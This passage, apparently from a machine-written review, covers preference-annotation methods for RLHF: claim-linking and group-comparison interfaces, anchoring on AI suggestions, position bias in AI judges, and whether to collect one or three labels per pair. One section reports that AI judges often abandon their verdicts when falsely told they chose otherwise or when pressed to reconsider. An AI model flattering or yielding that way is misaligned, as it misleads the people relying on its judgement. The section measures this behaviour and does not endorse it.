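2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
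3. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword on each line.

The full responses stay on the screen, and annotators can hide the claims if they don't want them.

For the two explanations of why the sky is blue, a claim in B about the wavelength of blue light would have no matching claim in A, so the annotator would quickly see what A leaves out. But A's main strength is that a nine-year-old can follow it, which is harder to see in a list of claims. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence.

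Researchers tested a new interface with 160 people on Prolific. Each person compared ten pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, five with the new interface and five on an ordinary side-by-side screen. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

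The "known answer" in this study was only the choice of the crowdworker who had held the original conversation, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with such choices just 63% of the time. The study also used only ten pairs, so another ten might give a different result. Shi and colleagues excluded pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 30 words, so the experiment can't show whether the interface discourages people from choosing by length, or whether a longer list of claims looks more impressive.

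If the errors are random, the gain could still be worth the time. Guessing would match half of the labels, so people beat chance by 11.6 points on the ordinary screen and by 16.3 points with the new interface. The second lead over chance is 1.4 times the first. The number of labels a developer needs falls with the square of this lead, so one label from the new interface would be worth about two ordinary ones. But the 4.7-point gain has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

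In a follow-up with 36 people, Shi and colleagues removed either the links or the grey shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with both features, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from 108 comparisons and has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences are too small to tell which feature helps. The researchers did not train a reward model on any of these labels.

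### Comparing groups of behaviours

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models using feedback on videos of simulated robots instead of text. Their interface arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The user selects two groups and chooses the better one, and the software converts this choice into preferences between individual clips. For example, comparing a group of eight with a group of five produces eight preferences.

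Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a one-legged robot to hop forwards. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, but people didn't necessarily make more judgements, because one choice between groups counts as several preferences. About 10.8% of the preferences from the group interface contradicted the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% of those from the pairwise interface.

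Robots trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 with the pairwise one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, it would win at least seven about 17% of the time. Participants also found the group interface harder to use.

The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement of 69%, which comes from simulated users on six tasks. Some of that improvement came from having more preferences. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences, the interactive method's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer significant. Group comparisons chosen by an algorithm did worse than pairwise ones. This suggests that choosing informative comparisons matters more than grouping. However, the simulated users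 chose their comparisons using the true rewards, which real users can't see.

The method would be hard to apply to chatbots. People can see at a glance that every robot in a group has fallen over, but they would have to read eight answers one by one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models. For text, the closest equivalent is probably ranking several responses with gaps between them. That format clearly outperformed other rankings only for photographs.

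### A tool that annotators praised but didn't all use

An early attempt at a better interface for text shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change has helped. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained annotators at Google who had been choosing the best of five summaries for at least six months. The new interface was easier to read and highlighted every occurrence of a selected word in the article and the summaries.

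Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the researchers had also changed the task, asking annotators to rank as many good summaries as they liked instead of choosing one. The annotators were new to the tool, and agreement rose to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations. The pilot therefore can't separate the effect of the interface from those of a harder task and lack of practice.

All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, yet one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool. Records of what annotators did were more informative than what they said. Annotators agreed less on items where they changed their top choice more often, so a developer could use these changes of choice to find difficult items without asking extra questions.

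*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has annotators highlight the passages they like and dislike in both responses before they choose the better one. This should make it harder to choose without reading, and the highlights show which parts of a response led to the preference. But the guidelines allow ties only "very, very rarely", which could bring back the problems of forced choices.

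### When AI suggests the answer

In some projects, an AI model suggests each label and a person checks it. This can save work if the suggestions are usually right, but it risks anchoring, in which people start from the suggested answer and adjust too little.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared three kinds of AI assistance with no assistance on subjective tasks, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models also scored better against these labels, which is unsurprising if annotators had partly copied their answers from a model.

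A close preference can reverse when a minority of annotators copy an AI's suggestion. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A when they work alone, but the AI suggests B and 30% of them accept its suggestion without reading the responses. B then gets 61.5% of the choices (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45). The reward gap changes from 0.20 in favour of A to 0.47 in favour of B, while agreement between annotators rises slightly, from 50.5% to 52.6%.

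*Bias in the Loop*, the experiment in which people checked emissions figures, shows which mistakes survive human checking. Each of its 2,784 participants checked ten figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and presented them as the work of an AI, so that they could control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong:

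| Error in the suggestion | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits or an invented number | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules in the instructions | 31% |

Participants were good at spotting mismatches with the table but usually missed errors that they could find only by applying the rules. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so we can't tell how much anchoring contributed to the missed errors. Some participants might have made the same mistakes if they had extracted the figures themselves.

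The researchers also tried to change how carefully people checked. Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Requiring people to correct errors made them accept more wrong figures, but also reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a more detailed analysis found no reliable difference.

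Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference. But a company that recruits AI enthusiasts to check its AI's work may get less careful checking.

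Preference labels should be at least as vulnerable to anchoring as emissions figures, because annotators have no table to check the AI's suggested winner against. A safer procedure is to record the annotator's own choice first, then show the suggestion and let them revise their answer. The developer can then compare the two answers to measure how much the AI influenced annotators. This takes longer than having annotators approve suggestions, but approving suggestions saved no time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

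### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges replace human annotators. Their labels are cheap and fast to collect but, like human labels, can depend on the order in which the responses are shown.

Newer models didn't always have smaller position effects. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the newest models of the time, and showed them each pair of responses in both orders. The share of verdicts for the first response differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 points for the newer GPT-5.4 and 19.2 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

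Two of the judges with the strongest position effects, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave nearly the same verdicts every time. Rerunning them with the responses in the same order would make their labels look trustworthy without revealing the position effect.

Position effects also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, which used chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, swapping the order changed the model's verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position effects are strongest when the responses are close in quality.

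Developers can correct for the order of responses more easily with AI judges than with people. A model can judge the same pair in both orders without remembering its first answer, and the developer can record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Another option is to have the model score each response separately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models, mostly from 2024. For every model, scores agreed with human preferences more often than direct choices did, although for some the difference was tiny. On harmlessness, Llama 3.1 405B matched human preferences 82% of the time with scores and 60% with choices.

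He et al. also trained language models on both kinds of AI feedback, scores and choices. Their training method, which used scores, produced helpful responses that GPT-4 Turbo rated better than a reference response 92.7% of the time. The best method that used choices reached 90.9%. But PPO, a standard method, reached only 72.9% with scores, so the algorithm mattered more than the form of the feedback. Because an AI judged the responses, it is unclear whether people would have noticed any improvement.

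AI judges seem to be less biased by length than they used to be. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every model. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if longer answers tend to be better, so the measure may be missing something.

Strong AI judges are much better than weak ones at recognising correct answers, but only slightly better at predicting what people prefer. Across the 21 judges, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on a benchmark of objective correctness, but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on human preferences, partly because people disagree with each other. AI judges are therefore a more convincing replacement for people when there is a right answer.

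### Judges that change their minds

Wu also tried a version of the swapped-choice trick on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

The judges could check the claim against their earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with just a letter and no reasons, four of the fifteen models became significantly easier to mislead. The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 was misled rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models were almost never misled, with or without reasons in their first answers, so some judges apparently did more than look up their earlier reasons.

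Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Thirteen models took a clean version of this test, and the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time.

This result is less worrying for ordinary AI labelling, where the judge gives one verdict and nobody disputes it. It matters more when a person discusses the verdict with the judge, or when the prompt reveals which response the developer prefers. Some reversals may be reasonable, because many of these pairs are close and another person's opinion is some evidence. But a judge that nearly always reverses its verdict when challenged cannot serve as an independent check on the person challenging it.

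### Can AI stand in for survey respondents?

Testing the wording of a question on language models before hiring annotators may not show how people will respond to it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, covering five effects that included acquiescence, the forbid/allow difference and the order of options. None of the models followed the human pattern on all five. All of them also changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors that make no difference to people.

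Chat models trained with RLHF reacted less than base models to most changes of wording, but more to typing errors. These were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Newer studies have still found response effects that differ from those in humans. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models in three languages for a tendency to say yes and instead found that they leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some recent models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

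AI models can help find typing errors or missing answer options in a draft, but they are poor at predicting which wording will bias people. Using several models as judges may cancel out some of their biases, as long as the models aren't all biased in the same direction.

### Cheap ways to find problems

Survey researchers recommend several inexpensive practices, which mostly reveal problems rather than fix them. The studies described here did not test whether these practices lead to better reward models.

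A pilot test is the most useful first step. A few people can try the task while thinking aloud, as in cognitive interviewing, and then a few dozen more label a small batch. This can reveal an ambiguous question before it affects thousands of labels.

Repeating some items later in the job shows how often annotators make the same choice again. With 300 repeats, a developer can estimate this test-retest agreement to within about five percentage points. The repeats should come late enough that annotators are unlikely to remember the originals.

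Software can easily log response times, changes of choice and the order of the items. In *Bias in the Loop*, the time people spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy, so response times, like attention checks, are better for catching the worst work than for grading everyone else's. The study's software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables, so the researchers could not analyse order effects.

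Publishing screenshots lets other researchers notice problems that a written description leaves out. The screenshot in *Bias in the Loop* shows the rules for a correct figure at the bottom of the screen, below the answer buttons. People could answer without reaching the rules, which may be one reason they missed so many errors that depended on those rules.

### One label per pair or three?

A developer who can afford 9,000 labels could have labellers judge 9,000 pairs once each or 3,000 pairs three times each. OpenAI faced this choice in an early project on summaries. According to Gooding and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised agreement to 77%. OpenAI still collected about one label per summary because it wanted to cover more summaries.

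These figures fit a simple model in which each labeller has an 83% chance of choosing the response that most people prefer. Two labellers then agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). The chance that a majority of three makes the popular choice is:

$$0.83^3 + 3 \times 0.83^2 \times 0.17 \approx 0.92$$

The majority is therefore more accurate on each pair, but the developer learns about only a third as many pairs. To see what this costs, suppose the developer wants to estimate how often people choose a bulleted list over plain paragraphs. If there are n pairs with m labels each, the variance of the estimate is:

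$$\frac{V_{\text{pairs}} + V_{\text{people}}/m}{n}$$

V_pairs measures how much the popularity of lists varies between pairs, and V_people measures how much people disagree about the same pair. More labels per pair reduce only the second part, while more pairs reduce both. If lists are the popular choice in 60% of pairs, V_pairs is about 0.105 and V_people about 0.141:

| | 9,000 pairs, one label each | 3,000 pairs, three labels each |
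|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the popular response as winner | 83% | 92% |
| Pairs with the wrong winner | 1,530 | About 230 |
| Margin of error for the preference for lists | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

With three labels per pair, the developer would need about 16,700 labels to estimate the preference for lists as precisely as 9,000 labels do with one per pair. Reward models learn general patterns like this preference, so one label per pair is usually better for training. This assumes the model averages over its examples. A model that makes many passes over the data may memorise wrong labels, which makes cleaner labels more valuable.

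Three labels per pair are better when each verdict matters, as with known-answer items or a small test set that people will inspect, and when pairs are scarce, for instance because doctors have to write the prompts. They also help distinguish pairs on which people agree from pairs on which they disagree. In the ResponseRank experiment, agreement among labelers was the most useful signal of preference strength.

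If the developer collects three labels, training on all of them is usually better than training on the majority alone, because majority voting magnifies a bias that annotators share. If 55% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses, a majority of three will choose it about 57% of the time, and the false reward for length will rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

Labeling most pairs once and a few repeatedly lets the developer cover many pairs and still measure how consistent the labels are. For example, with 9,000 labels, one annotator could judge each of 7,800 pairs, and three different annotators could judge each of another 300. Annotators could use the remaining 300 labels to judge some of their own earlier pairs again. The developer would still cover 8,100 different pairs, and could estimate inter-annotator agreement to within about four percentage points and test-retest agreement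 to within about five.
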